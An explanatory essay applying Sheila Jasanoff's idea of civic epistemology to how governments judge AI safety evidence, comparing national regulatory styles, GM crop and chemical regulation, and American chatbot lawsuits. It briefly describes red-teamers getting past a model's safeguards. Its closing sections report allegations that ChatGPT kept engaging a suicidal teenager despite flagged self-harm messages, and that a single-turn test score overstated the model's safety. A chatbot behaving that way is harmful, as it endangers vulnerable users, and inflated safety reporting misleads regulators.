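# How national traditions shape what counts as evidence that an AI system is safe

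## What is a civic epistemology?

Governments that oversee artificial intelligence (AI) rely heavily on tests to judge whether a new model is safe enough for people to use. Two governments can read the same test report correctly and still disagree about whether it shows that the model is safe. Suppose a developer sends one report to officials in Washington, London, Brussels and Beijing. With the model's protections switched off, testers found that it could help a trained chemist past two hard steps in making a nerve agent. With the protections on, it refused 990 of 1,000 dangerous requests, and a hired team of attackers needed sixty hours to get past the protections. One official might focus on the 99 per cent refusal rate and another on the ten failures, while others might ask who paid the attackers or why the requests did not come from an official list.

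One possible explanation is that countries differ in what they accept as proof. A *civic epistemology* is the settled way a political community produces, tests and accepts knowledge for public decisions. Sheila Jasanoff, who studies science, law and politics at Harvard, introduced the idea in *Designs on Nature* (2005), a comparison of biotechnology policy in the United States, Britain and Germany. It is not yet clear whether the idea also explains how governments judge AI. National habits may matter less than industrial interest or the capacity to run tests.

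### What a test report on an AI model contains

The imagined report concerns a *frontier model*, a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability available at the time. An *evaluation* is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. In *red-teaming*, testers act as attackers and try to make the model misbehave, for instance by disguising a forbidden question as fiction. A *safeguard* is a measure developers use to prevent misuse of a capability: a filter on questions and answers, training that makes the model refuse, monitoring of users, or a limit on who gets access.

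A developer uses results like these to support a *safety claim*, a statement that a system will not cause a named harm above some level under stated conditions. An *inability claim* is a safety claim based on the model lacking the capability needed to cause the harm. In a *safeguard claim*, the developer accepts that the model has the capability and relies on the protections instead. The developer in the example cannot make an inability claim about nerve agents, because the testers saw the capability with the protections off. It has to argue that the safeguards will hold, but a thief who copied the model's files could remove them. An inability claim can also fail, because the testers may not have tried hard enough to draw out the capability, or somebody may train the model further after the test.

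Four public bodies stand closest to this kind of evidence:

- CAISI is the AI testing centre in the US Commerce Department, renamed CAISSI in autumn 2026.
- AISI is the UK government's AI Security Institute, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025.
- The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models.
- The CAC, the Cyberspace Administration of China, controls whether public generative AI services may launch.

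### More than a lack of knowledge

Jasanoff asked how whole communities come to "know things in common", and she treated the authority of science as something that itself needs explaining. Quarrels over science and policy are more often blamed on the public not knowing enough, an explanation scholars call the "deficit model". Eigi (2013), in *Knowing things in common*, describes the research programme behind this model. Researchers assume that science is valid everywhere, use questionnaires to measure how much of it people understand, attribute hostility to ignorance, and propose more popular science as the remedy. Jasanoff (2022), in *The Discontents of Truth & Trust in 21st Century America*, objects that the model cannot explain why people in some societies believe the same falsehood more readily than people in others.

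The deficit model explains little about the four officials, all of whom presumably know what a refusal rate is. Specialists disagree too. Jasanoff told an interviewer in Harvard Magazine's *What Makes a Fact, According to a Harvard Social Scientist* that observations of complex phenomena rarely lead to one clear conclusion, and that experts from different disciplines read them differently. Countries can also reach different judgements from the same science. In *Epistemic Subsidiarity*, Jasanoff (2013) recalls that rich countries differed over dangerous chemicals even though they all relied on the same research and many observers in the 1970s had expected them to reach similar judgements. She also found no persuasive evidence that differences in public knowledge explained the later disputes over genetically modified (GM) crops.

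Jasanoff has defined civic epistemology in more than one way. *Civic Epistemologies* defines it by what publics expect of the state when it produces, tests and uses expert knowledge. *Restoring reason* (Jasanoff, 2005) defines it by practice, as the mix of ways in which a community makes, presents, checks and applies knowledge in public. The difference matters for AI because most citizens have no settled expectation about how to test a chatbot for skill in chemistry, so evidence of a country's civic epistemology has to come mainly from what its institutions do. The term *national style*, meaning a recurring pattern in how one country's institutions demand and judge evidence, fits that evidence better.

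Such patterns, if they exist, should be slow to change. Jasanoff and Joly (2019), in *Sheila Jasanoff*, describe civic epistemologies as rooted in long national histories and institutions, so that earlier choices shape later ones. If this is right, regulators of AI, a field that arrived with few procedures of its own, should turn to the kinds of proof that their country already trusts in other fields. The idea would be much less convincing if agencies in all four capitals settled on the same tests and interpreted the results the same way.

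### The six dimensions

Jasanoff divided civic epistemology into six dimensions, each of which is really a question to ask about a country's practice.

Participation is about who helps to make and judge public knowledge. American regulatory statutes often give "interested and affected parties" a right to take part, and the interest is commonly economic. In some other countries, Jasanoff notes, the right comes with a position in society, such as membership of a trade union, business organisation or professional body. British officials have tended to invite the people they want to hear. A university laboratory that found its own way past the nerve-agent safeguards might have a right to present that result to the regulator, might have to wait for an invitation, or might have no channel for it at all.

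Accountability concerns why anyone should trust the people who produce the knowledge, and what happens when they get it wrong. Jasanoff compared two official inquiries. After BSE, the "mad cow" disease that spread from British cattle to people, the British inquiry blamed institutions that had failed to act on common knowledge, but it cleared individuals who had erred while sincerely doing their duty. The American commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 treated agencies' failure to push their analysis far enough as the inexcusable error. Suppose government testers clear the imagined model and a criminal then uses it. A British-style inquiry would examine whether the testers had acted conscientiously on what they could see. An American-style inquiry would examine which tests they had skipped, and lawyers would ask the same in court. Companies can copy some of these forms of accountability.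 Meta, for example, set up an Oversight Board that issues reasoned, court-like opinions on content moderation. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026), which applies Jasanoff's concept to AI, argues that such procedures can justify how a company uses its power over public speech but not why it should hold that power.

Demonstration is how people in authority show the public that a claim is true. In Jasanoff's account, American leaders often win support for a policy with public technological trials that show it working. British authorities did not concede that BSE could pass to humans until epidemiologists had found a new disease, and they were reluctant to estimate an upper limit on human infections until they had several years of cases. An open contest in which anyone may attack a model's safeguards would be an American-style demonstration. The British habit of waiting for cases would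 be hard to apply to frontier models, since some of the harms that officials fear most have not happened yet.

Jasanoff uses "objectivity" to mean the ways officials show that nobody has bent a decision to suit themselves. American agencies, which face frequent legal challenge, prefer numbers and formal methods such as quantitative risk assessment. She calls this the "view from nowhere", a phrase borrowed from the philosopher Thomas Nagel. The British counterpart is a "view from everywhere", an account that all reasonable parties have come to accept. *Locating the 'culture wars' in laboratory animal research* (Davies, 2021) found the contrast in arguments over cages for laboratory animals. American reviewers looked for formal statistical evidence before they would agree to larger cages, while a notion like "animal integrity", which is hard to measure, had some standing in European debate.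 For the imagined model, an American agency would prefer the 99 per cent refusal rate, ideally with a margin of error, to a panel's agreed opinion. Jasanoff also points out that quantitative techniques affect which risks officials notice, and it is much easier to count refusals of chemistry questions than to measure a slow decline in users' own judgement.

What makes someone an expert also varies. *Judgment Under Siege* (Jasanoff 2005) gives the fullest comparison. In the United States, people become experts by gaining professional recognition. A British expert also needs a record of public service and a reputation for good judgement, while a German expert ideally represents a field of experience wider than their own specialism. So an American panel on the imagined report might consist of much-cited computer scientists. A British panel might have a trusted former chief scientist as its chair,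 and a German one would include people from industry, labour and research. Jasanoff thinks each arrangement has a weakness. American debate focuses on the purity of the knowledge, and people repeatedly claim that politics has captured the experts. British reliance on the good judgement of a few people failed badly over BSE. Once German committees include every recognised viewpoint, they leave no room for anyone else to intervene.

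The last dimension is the visibility of expert bodies, meaning how much of their work outsiders can see. Davies contrasts the open deliberations of American expert bodies with British decisions on animal research, many of which remain opaque to the public. AI adds new reasons for secrecy. A full account of how the attackers got past the safeguards would show others how to do the same. Abiri distinguishes two further obstacles. Machine learning is too complex for even many experts to understand, and companies deliberately withhold data and design as trade secrets. American authorities now also use classified tests of AI models, despite the country's reputation for openness. This is an early sign that a country's style need not carry over to AI unchanged.

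### Three countries compared

Jasanoff called the civic epistemology of the United States contentious, Britain's communitarian and Germany's consensus-seeking. The American and British entries below follow Davies's adaptation of the table in *Designs on Nature*. The German entries condense Jasanoff's writing on German expert committees and, for the first and third rows, her later writing on German regulation.

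| Dimension | United States (contentious) | Britain (communitarian) | Germany (consensus-seeking) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making public knowledge | Pluralist, interest-based | Embodied in trusted persons, service-based | Corporatist: major organised interests negotiate |
| Accountability | Assumes distrust; legal | Assumes trust; relational | Rests on the balanced make-up of the committee |
| Demonstration | Sociotechnical experiments | Empirical science | Reasoning that others can retrace (*nachvollziehbar*) |
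| Objectivity | Formal, numerical, reasoned | Consultative, negotiated | All recognised viewpoints joined in one judgement |
| Expertise | Professional skills | Experience | Standing for a wider field, with institutional backing |
| Visibility of expert bodies | Transparent | Variable | Closed to outsiders once set up |

These cells summarise case studies rather than measurements, and their wording varies. A similar table Jasanoff published the same year lists "formal analytic methods" instead of professional skills as the American basis of expertise, and it omits visibility. A more serious worry is how much the labels predict. Davies found that authority over the daily care of laboratory animals is concentrated in professional veterinarians in the United States but spread across many named roles in Britain. The labels "pluralist" and "trusted persons" might well have suggested the opposite.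 Davies nonetheless reads both arrangements as expressions of national civic epistemology, citing the profession's high standing in the United States. That may be right, but a scheme that can explain either result afterwards is of little use for predicting one.

### The European Union and China

The book gives no direct support for talking about a European or a Chinese civic epistemology. Jasanoff examined the EU as a level of government above the three countries, not as a nation with its own culture of proof. Treating it as one would have been odd, because the EU then contained both Britain and Germany, whose practices differ on most rows of the table. EU policy has sometimes let such differences remain. Under its rule of "coexistence", as Jasanoff describes it, member states may strike their own balance between GM and conventional farming as long as they do not compromise the choices of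 others. There may still be a distinct EU way of judging AI, but evidence for it would have to come from how EU institutions themselves behave, and what looks like a style could also be a compromise among twenty-seven governments.

China does not appear in the book, and Jasanoff acknowledged that comparisons up to then had mostly concerned Western countries. She extended the work to India, where the company, the government and the victims each relied on their own experts after the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal, and no inquiry produced an account that all of them accepted. The case suggests that a country may have no single agreed way of settling public facts. *Cultures of care?* (Friese, Nuyts and Pardo-Guerra, 2019) draws on Prainsack's application of the concept to Israeli policy on cloning and stem cells.

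There is little material on China. *Why should we promote public engagement with science?* (2014) mentions work by Hepeng Jia and Li Liu on Chinese pilot projects in public participation, including the country's first consensus conference, a meeting at which lay citizens question experts and write a joint opinion. These projects don't show how the CAC weighs a test result, so a claim about a Chinese style would need evidence from Chinese regulators.

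### Knowledge, or only agreement?

A community can agree on something false. Abiri distinguishes public acceptance from technical safety, arguing that even a perfectly benevolent AI system could face a crisis of legitimacy if people denied its right to govern them. A regulator has at least as much reason to worry about the opposite case, in which people are content with a dangerous model because the evidence came in a form they were used to trusting. Jasanoff's account describes how communities come to accept knowledge claims, but it was not meant to distinguish good acceptance from bad, so Eigi turns to the philosopher Helen Longino for that.

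Longino begins from a logical gap. Evidence never dictates the one hypothesis that would explain it, so anybody who moves from results to a conclusion relies on background assumptions, often without noticing them. Take the sixty hours that the attackers needed. To conclude from this that the safeguards are adequate, one has to assume something about how long a real criminal would persist, and with what skill. The people who wrote the report may all share the assumption, in which case none of them will see it. Critics who do not share it can drag it into view, and then the authors have to defend the claim or change it. On Longino's account, a community's knowledge is objective to the degree that it makes this sort of criticism possible. She gives four criteria:

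- The community has recognised public venues for criticism.
- Its members share standards for judging which criticisms are relevant and what would count as an adequate reply.
- It responds to criticism.
- Its members have a tempered equality of intellectual authority. Technical expertise still counts, but so does a general ability to analyse and argue, and specialists cannot end a discussion by rank alone.

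Eigi applies these to one of Jasanoff's German cases. A 1990 law required a public hearing before anyone released genetically modified organisms into the environment, and the first project to go through one was a field of modified petunias. The researchers came prepared to discuss the planting's scientific value and its particular risks. Environmental activists wanted to debate whether genetic engineering was necessary or justified at all, which the researchers saw as sabotage. The authorities approved the planting, and the hearing requirement was dropped several years later. In Eigi's analysis, the law provided a venue and a duty to respond, but the two sides had no shared standard for what counted as a relevant objection, and contributions from people without technical training risked being given less weight. Eigi calls the outcome a failure of both knowledge and democracy.

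A hearing on a frontier model could go the same way, with engineers defending refusal rates to an audience that wants to know why anyone should build the model at all. Closed testing has a different weakness by Longino's criteria. A classified programme may well include able critics, but the agency that runs the tests chooses them, and outsiders who would question a shared assumption never see it.

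Meeting the four criteria does not guarantee being right, and political theorists disagree about how much to rely on procedure. Hélène Landemore holds that a democracy needs a standard of correctness independent of its own procedures. Jasanoff replies that such a standard is hard to find, because what a society accepts as fact for policy results from methods of observation and argument that it already approves. Landemore seems to have the stronger argument on inability claims, because a committee's way of reasoning does not change whether the model can get the chemist past those two steps. Whether sixty hours of resistance is enough, however, depends on how much risk people will bear and on who has to do the convincing.

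## How well do national styles explain past decisions about risk?

Jasanoff developed the idea of civic epistemology by studying disputes over biotechnology. Genetically modified crops are therefore its best-documented case, but they are a weak test of it, because a theory fitted to a set of events will usually describe those events well. Other risks are a fairer test, and it explains decisions about some of them poorly.

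### One technology, several kinds of proof

In the 1980s American officials decided that modified plants needed no law of their own. A 1986 federal framework divided the work among the agriculture department, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) under existing statutes. The agencies regulated by product, looking at the finished plant or food and giving little weight to the technique used to make it. In 1992 the FDA announced that it would treat most foods from modified plants like other foods, and it made consultation voluntary for developers. The evidence that mattered was how a new food compared with its ordinary counterpart, for instance whether a new maize contained toxins or allergens that ordinary maize did not.

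European law regulated a crop because of the technique used to make it. A company had to send a member state an assessment of the crop's effects on health and the environment, and the other member states could then vote on it. Germany also held public hearings. At the Cologne hearing on petunias, citizens demanded German translations of the scientific papers, many of which were in English. Officials could not believe the citizens were serious, and critics called the request a diversion. An amendment ended the hearings in 1993.

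At about the same time, a Californian county refused to translate a 1,000-page report on a planned toxic-waste incinerator near Kettleman City, where 70 per cent of the 1,100 residents spoke Spanish. The residents sued and won. Jasanoff's essay *The Dilemma of Environmental Democracy*, in Issues in Science and Technology, compares the two disputes. Much the same request met opposite responses, as one would expect from a theory of national styles. But the Californians could go to court, and a lawyer could explain the difference by the statutes alone.

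Britain ran an experiment on crops genetically modified to tolerate herbicides that kill most plants. Farmers could spray these crops late in the season and reach weeds that had escaped earlier treatment. English Nature, the government's wildlife adviser, feared for the insects and birds that live on those weeds. Squire, one of the trial's scientists, writes in the memoir *Some personal remarks on the Farm Scale Evaluations of GMHT crops* that countries already growing the crops had never studied the question on a large scale.

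The researchers split each field in half, sowing one half with a conventional variety and the other with the modified one, so that weather, soil and field history were much the same for both. *Design of the farm-scale evaluations of genetically modified herbicide-tolerant crops* describes the randomised block design, in which each field is a block. The team calculated that it needed 60 to 75 sites for each crop to detect an effect above the ordinary variation of farming. It ended up with 266 fields, according to *Automated Discovery of Food Webs from Ecological Data Using Logic-Based Machine Learning*. Field workers counted weeds and sucked up insects at fixed points in both halves.

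| Crop | Fields | Effect on wildlife in the modified half | Government's position, March 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maize | 68 | Better for many groups, with more weeds and weed seeds | Approval in principle, with conditions |
| Spring oilseed rape | 67 | Worse for many groups | Opposed |
| Beet | 66 | Worse for many groups | Opposed |
| Winter oilseed rape | 65 | Broadly as for spring rape and beet | No results yet |

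Farmers Weekly's *Final GM crop trial shows wildlife gap* noted when the winter results came out that the effects came from the herbicides and their timing. The inserted genes played no part, so American regulators who looked only at the plant would have had no reason to look for the effects.

The result for modified maize depended on the conventional maize it was compared with. Farmers had sprayed much of the conventional crop with atrazine, a weedkiller so effective that almost any alternative would leave more wildlife, and the EU was about to phase it out. Opposition politicians called the comparison invalid. The environment secretary, Margaret Beckett, replied in a statement printed in Hansard (2004), the record of parliamentary debates, that independent scientists had re-examined the results and still found them valid. She nonetheless required the companies to monitor herbicide use on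 conventional maize and to bring new evidence if they wanted to renew their licence in 2006. Bayer withdrew the modified maize within weeks. In *Approval and withdrawal of GM crops in the UK* (2004), the campaign group Scientists for Global Responsibility welcomed the news that no modified crop was likely to be grown commercially for several years.

Much of this looks British in Jasanoff's sense. Ministers waited for field observations and then followed a committee of scientific advisers. Other parts do not fit that style. The trial's design was public and became a target for anyone who opposed the planting. The government also paid for a national debate, in which more than 37,000 people gave their views, according to UK Parliament's *GM Crops in the UK* (2004). Most were uneasy about the crops, but Beckett told Parliament that nobody had intended the debate as a referendum. Some of the caution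 has a simpler, economic explanation. A review had found that the existing crops offered British farmers only small benefits, so the country lost little by waiting three more years for evidence.

The disagreement reached the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2003. EU countries had approved no new modified crop since October 1998, and the United States, which put its lost farm exports at $300 million a year, complained together with Canada and Argentina. According to the University of Reading's *WTO News Item, 29 September 2006* (2006), the panel ruled in 2006 that the EU had a moratorium, which the EU had denied, and that it had unduly delayed 24 of the 27 products at issue. The panel also found that the national bans in some member states were not based on the risk assessments that trade rules require. It rejected many of the other claims and did not decide whether modified crops were safe.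 Howse and Horn, in *European Communities Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*, thought that a later appeal ruling would reduce the influence of some of the panel's findings.

Jasanoff, the leading theorist of these differences, also took part in a dispute about them. She was one of five academics who filed an *Amicus Curiae Brief* with the panel (Busch, Grove-White and colleagues, 2004).

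Rules that took effect in 2004 changed what the EU accepted as proof that food was free of genetically modified ingredients. Inspectors had previously tested products for modified material. Under the new rules they relied on records tracing ingredients from the farm to the shop, even for refined oils in which no test could detect modified material. American and Canadian officials objected that this was not sound science.

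### Why American agencies count

The American preference for numerical evidence of risk dates partly from a 1980 Supreme Court ruling on benzene, which causes leukaemia. In the late 1970s the Occupational Safety and Health Administration had cut the permitted level in workplace air from ten parts per million to one. It reasoned that nobody could show any level to be safe, so the limit should be as low as industry could manage. The court struck the rule down. Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for four of the nine justices, held that the agency first had to show that the existing exposure posed a "significant risk". He wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water would clearly not be significant, but a one-in-a-thousand chance of death from regularly breathing petrol fumes might well be.

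Stevens denied that he was imposing a "mathematical straitjacket", but an agency that expected a lawsuit had a strong reason to include a numerical estimate of the risk in its record. The decision also placed the *burden of proof* on the government, which had to produce convincing evidence of a significant risk or lose the stricter limit, even if the science was too weak to settle the question.

The EPA faced pressure from industry and environmentalists as well as the courts. Jasanoff describes how the agency began with about seven principles for judging whether a chemical caused cancer, which it could state in ordinary language. One was to count benign and malignant tumours in test animals equally. Industry and environmentalists both pressed for fuller explanations, and the principles grew into elaborate estimates of probability. In the mid-1990s the agency spent nearly three years on a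 2,000-page assessment of dioxin, which the public met with disbelief.

The political scientist Robert Kagan called the wider pattern *adversarial legalism*, a way of making policy and settling disputes through litigation in which the opposing parties and their lawyers gather and attack most of the evidence. He traced it to a public that wants protection from government but distrusts concentrated power, so authority is divided and courts can overrule officials. A dispute over a power plant at Storm King Mountain on the Hudson shows how this affects science. Experts for the utility and for the Atomic Energy Commission built rival models of the plant's effect on striped bass, and each side dismissed the other's model as biased by self-interest. They reached roughly similar conclusions only after both agreed to use a much simpler model and measure short-term damage.

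Kagan's explanation, unlike Jasanoff's, is mostly institutional, so it should weaken wherever nobody has the right to sue. If American officials treat AI evidence the same way even when no court is likely to review it, that would favour a deeper cultural explanation. In *Regulatory Encounters* (2000), which Kagan edited with Lee Axelrad, researchers followed multinational companies doing similar work in the United States and abroad. They found that American regulation was usually more legalistic and more expensive to deal with but did not generally protect people better, so a country's distinctive way of arguing about risk does not always change the results.

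### Vogel's reversal

*National Styles of Regulation* (1986), by David Vogel, also a political scientist, compared environmental policy in Britain and the United States. British inspectors negotiated quietly with companies, while American agencies wrote strict rules and fought over them in public. In *The Politics of Precaution* (2012), Vogel argued that American rules on health, safety and the environment had tended to be stricter than European ones until about 1990, and that the reverse had been true since. On this account, Europe had taken over much of what he had earlier called the American style.

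Vogel attributed the change to shifts in public opinion, political leaders' preferences and the criteria officials used to judge policy. In an earlier essay for IDDRI, a French research institute, he also discussed regulatory failures, of which BSE was the most damaging. None of these is a deep national habit. If a scandal and a change of government can alter a country's style within a decade or so, the style explains rather little.

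Critics doubted that there had been a reversal. In *Better Ways to Study Regulatory Elephants*, Wiener, Swedlow and colleagues (2013) pointed out that Vogel had the timing of one of his causes wrong. He had argued that cost-benefit analysis restrained American regulators after 1990, but presidents Carter and Reagan had introduced it at least a decade earlier, and the EU began using its own version in 2001. Their larger objection was that Vogel had chosen his cases because they were prominent, so readers could not tell whether they were typical.

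### A hundred risks chosen at random

In *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States*, Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues (2005) had already tried to solve that problem. They gathered 403 lists of risks from 252 publications and removed duplicates and entries about other regions, leaving 2,878 distinct risks, from crime to construction. They then drew 100 at random and researched how Europe and the United States had each regulated them in every year from 1970 to 2004.

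A risk scored +1 for each year in which Europe had the stricter rules, −1 for each year in which the United States did, and 0 if the two were equal or the researchers could not tell which was stricter. If American rules were stricter for the first twenty years and European rules for the last fifteen, the average would be (−20 + 15) ÷ 35, or about −0.14. Two researchers independently scored every risk, resolved their disagreements, and weighted each score by how confident they were in it.

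The weighted average was 0.04 and the unweighted average was −0.02, on a scale from −1 to +1, and neither differed significantly from zero. Of the 100 risks, 33 were regulated equally strictly by both sides throughout the period. Europe was stricter throughout on 11 and the United States on 9. Europe became stricter relative to the United States on 21, the United States became stricter relative to Europe on 14, and the other 12 showed no simple trend. After about 1990, Europe became slightly stricter overall relative to the United States, but the shift was no bigger than if three to six of the 100 risks had switched sides completely. Only five risks showed the full reversal that Vogel described. The team concluded that there are "no simple or categorical national styles of regulation".

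Vogel replied that he was interested in important risks caused by business. Wiener and colleagues then looked at the 80 or so risks in their sample that business had at least partly caused, and the same five reversals made up only 6 per cent of them. Focusing on important risks did not clearly help Vogel's case either. Tobacco and fine-particle air pollution kill very large numbers of people, and the United States had been more cautious than Europe about both since 1990. The United States had also been stricter about BSE, especially in deciding who could give blood. Fabry and Garbasso (2014), in *The Reality of Precaution*, summarise the same group's work as showing "occasional and selective" precaution on both sides of the Atlantic. GM food did fit the stereotype of a cautious Europe, which probably helps explain why it became the standard example.

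The study has limits that its authors acknowledge. They compared rules as written and did not check enforcement. They counted a lack of information as a tie, which pulled the average towards zero, and they found no information on regulation for twelve of the 100 risks. They also looked for the strictest country in Europe on each risk, so the comparison hides differences between European countries such as Sweden and Italy.

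A bigger limitation for a theory about evidence is that the scores measure how strict the rules were, but not what proof officials demanded before writing them. If an American agency limited a chemical after a lawsuit and a German agency set an equally strict limit after a committee negotiated it, both would get the same score. So the study is strong evidence against the belief that Europeans fear risk and Americans embrace it, but it provides little evidence about the narrower claim that they argue about risk in different ways.

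### What is left of the theory

The most serious objection is that scholars infer national styles from the same decisions the styles are supposed to explain. They call a country empirical because it demands field trials, then use its empiricism to explain the field trials. Defenders can avoid this circularity by looking at what officials asked for before anyone knew the answer, or by describing a style in one field and using it to predict behaviour in another. Jasanoff's use of BSE alongside biotechnology is a step in that direction, but few scholars have written down their predictions in advance.

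National styles also change. In American cancer policy, officials moved from plain principles to probabilities in about twenty years. This somewhat weakens the defence that Vogel's reversal was mostly about strictness and that ways of arguing may last longer. Countries also copy each other. Wiener and colleagues read the spread of impact assessment from Washington to Brussels as borrowing between connected systems, which makes it hard to treat each side as a separate culture.

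Countries are not uniform either. Since 1990 the United States has been stricter than Europe on terrorism and more relaxed about genetically modified food. Germany created public hearings and abolished them within three years. If styles belong to particular agencies or professions, calling them national explains little. The most defensible version of the theory is only that legal rights and established procedures affect the form that evidence takes, and that new regulators tend to inherit them. The particular risk seems to have much more influence on how cautious the final decision is.

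### Regulatory style in AI

Recent work on AI supports part of this. Harcourt, Radaelli and Trein (2026), in *A question of style?*, compared the EU with the United States. They find that the EU tries to anticipate risks and cover them with one comprehensive set of rules, the 2024 AI Act, while American lawmakers act when a specific risk has become clear, sector by sector and state by state. Surprisingly, they conclude that the American approach is on the whole more stringent in practice, because authorities can enforce it more easily. They also think it leaves more room to learn from experience, as states copy whatever works elsewhere.

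That is another reason not to judge a law's strictness by its length. The conclusion may prove premature about Europe, where authorities had little time to enforce an act whose duties were taking effect in stages. In an earlier conference paper, *A Question of (Regulatory) Style?*, the same three scholars wrote that much would depend on implementation. They also considered several causes of the difference, including the economics of the digital industry, pressure groups, attitudes to risk and the structure of federalism. Like Vogel, they study how governments make and apply rules, and evidence is only one part of that.

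Mark and Morison (2025), in *Governing AI Decision-Making*, argue that the differences are narrowing. They read policy documents on the use of algorithms in public decisions and found that each power described its problem differently. American officials worried about falling behind in innovation, European officials about a lack of public trust, and Chinese officials about stability. From 2024, however, all three began to soften their rules to favour innovation, which is a serious challenge to the view that national traditions keep policies different. But Mark and Morison selected documents for their prominence, and the documents end in early 2025, so the softening may have been temporary. Three governments can also relax their rules together and still require different kinds of proof.

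### Three rival explanations

*Industrial interest* is the simplest alternative explanation. On this view, a government asks for evidence that its own companies can supply cheaply, and asks for less when they stand to gain a lot. This explains the GM dispute about as well as national style does, because American farmers were already growing and exporting the crops, while British farmers had little to gain from them. It explains the German law of 1990 less well, because protesters and the Green Party won that law in a country with a large chemical industry.

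Another possible explanation is *state capacity and access to models*. An agency can demand only evidence that it can produce or check. Britain could survey 266 fields because its research institutes had the staff and farmers let them in. Access is harder to get with AI. A ministry can plant a company's seed in ordinary soil, but a closed AI model runs on computers that the developer controls, and testers may see only what the developer allows.

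The remaining rival explanation is *security threat*. Officials who fear that terrorists or a hostile state will use a technology may want secret tests of its most dangerous abilities, whatever their country's usual habits. The GM crops case doesn't test this explanation, but the American record on terrorism at least shows that a country with a reputation for tolerating risk can become very cautious when it feels under attack.

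| Explanation | What it predicts about AI oversight | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| National style | AI bodies copy the forms of proof that older regulators in the same country use, and officials in different countries read the same result differently | Governments settle on the same tests and draw the same conclusions, or one government abruptly changes the evidence it accepts |
| Industrial interest | Demands are lighter where domestic developers are strong, and ease when those developers object | A government imposes expensive tests on its own leading companies while their foreign competitors escape them |
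| State capacity and access | Agencies with skilled staff and access to models run their own tests, and the rest rely on documents or on other people's results | A well-equipped agency with full access still prefers paperwork |
| Security threat | Governments move towards secret tests for skills useful in weapons or cyberattacks, especially after an incident | Governments that fear the same attack ask for different evidence |

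These explanations can all be partly true, and some observations fit more than one. European officials' reliance on documents could reflect the tradition behind the paper trail for genetically modified food, or a shortage of people able to test a model. If they keep asking for the documents after hiring testers, that would suggest tradition is the reason. American classified testing is more informative, because the style theory predicts open contests and published numbers, while the security explanation predicts secrecy.

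## How do American courts and investigators test safety claims?

A company that publishes a voluntary safety report chooses which tests to run and which results to print. In an American lawsuit, it loses some of that control because the other side can demand unpublished results, question the people who ran the tests, and call experts who interpret the figures differently. One would expect such a contest from both Jasanoff's account of a contentious America and Kagan's account of adversarial legalism, but how much it reveals is a separate question.

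Two lawsuits over the deaths of teenagers show how American courts test safety claims in practice. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies in a federal court in Florida after her 14-year-old son killed himself. The company's app, Character.AI, lets people talk to invented characters. In August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, in a state court in San Francisco over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam.

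### The complaint

A lawsuit begins with a complaint, which sets out the plaintiff's alleged facts and legal claims. Nobody has tested the facts yet, and the plaintiff's lawyers pick the most damaging ones. But they can also make comparisons that a company would leave out of its own report.

The *Raine v. OpenAI First Amended Complaint*, which the family's lawyers filed in October 2025, draws on Adam Raine's chat logs, OpenAI's published documents, press reports and remarks by former employees. His parents had the logs only because they searched his devices after he died. According to the lawyers, OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90 per cent confidence, but OpenAI's systems never ended a conversation. They also say the software gave a risk score of zero to the last photograph he sent, hours before his death.

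The lawyers also challenged a published test score. GPT-4o, the model Adam used, had scored 100 per cent on handling requests for self-harm instructions. When OpenAI published results for its successor, GPT-5, in August 2025, it included a test with several rounds of conversation, on which GPT-4o scored 73.5 per cent. The lawyers infer that the perfect score came from single questions, whereas Adam was exchanging hundreds of messages a day. On the day the Raines first sued, OpenAI wrote in a blog post that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions".

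The comparison narrows the original safety claim a good deal, from "the model handles these requests safely" to "it handles them safely when somebody asks once". But the two tests may have differed in difficulty as well as length, so longer conversations may not account for the whole drop. The 73.5 per cent figure also doesn't mean that a quarter of ordinary conversations about suicide go wrong.

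The rest of the argument concerns OpenAI's written rules for its models. Guidelines from 2022 required ChatGPT to refuse requests for self-harm content. In May 2024, five days before GPT-4o came out, OpenAI replaced them with an instruction that the assistant "should not change or quit the conversation", and in February 2025 it left self-harm off its list of disallowed content. Ostrovsky (2025) reported in TIME that, according to the family's lawyers, this turned a case about reckless indifference into one about intentional misconduct, which could mean higher damages. The documents only partly support the lawyers, because the same rules also required the model to encourage people to seek support and to offer crisis resources, and a flat refusal might leave a suicidal person with nobody to talk to. Evidence of what OpenAI's staff intended would have to come from their emails.

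OpenAI replied in November 2025 that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times. The company added that he had reported suicidal thoughts that began years before he used ChatGPT, and that a full reading of the chats showed the chatbot had not caused his death, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI counted these referrals to help in the same logs that the other side used to count the warnings the software raised.

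### The motion to dismiss

The company usually responds first with a motion to dismiss, arguing that the law would give the plaintiff no remedy even if every alleged fact were true. The judge weighs no evidence at this stage. In *Argast vs Uber Technologies Inc*, a tentative ruling in a California injury case, McLaughlin (2023) accepted the claim that the Uber app was a "product" because the plaintiffs had alleged it, and left proof for later.

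Whether software counts as a product matters a great deal in the chatbot suits. Under strict product liability, a plaintiff has to show that a product was defective and caused the injury, but doesn't have to show that the maker was careless. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), an article from a University of Minnesota law journal, notes that courts have typically treated software as a service, which falls outside the doctrine. If OpenAI wins on this point, the families can still argue negligence, but they will need much more evidence about what the company knew and how it behaved.

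Character Technologies relied mainly on the First Amendment's protection of free speech. On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of Garcia's case. According to Courthouse News, she wrote that the company had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech" (an LLM, or large language model, is the kind of system behind a chatbot). She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about ideas expressed in the chats.

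The ruling was narrower than some headlines suggested. Conway was not prepared to call the output speech "at this stage", and the Free Speech Center reported that the company could still assert its users' right to receive what the chatbot produced. Legal Newsline noted that Conway dismissed a claim that the defendants had intentionally inflicted emotional distress. Claims against Google, which Garcia accused of helping to develop the technology, went ahead. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, by the free-speech group FIRE, criticises the judge's constitutional analysis as cursory and points out that defendants have no automatic right to appeal immediately when a federal judge denies a motion to dismiss.

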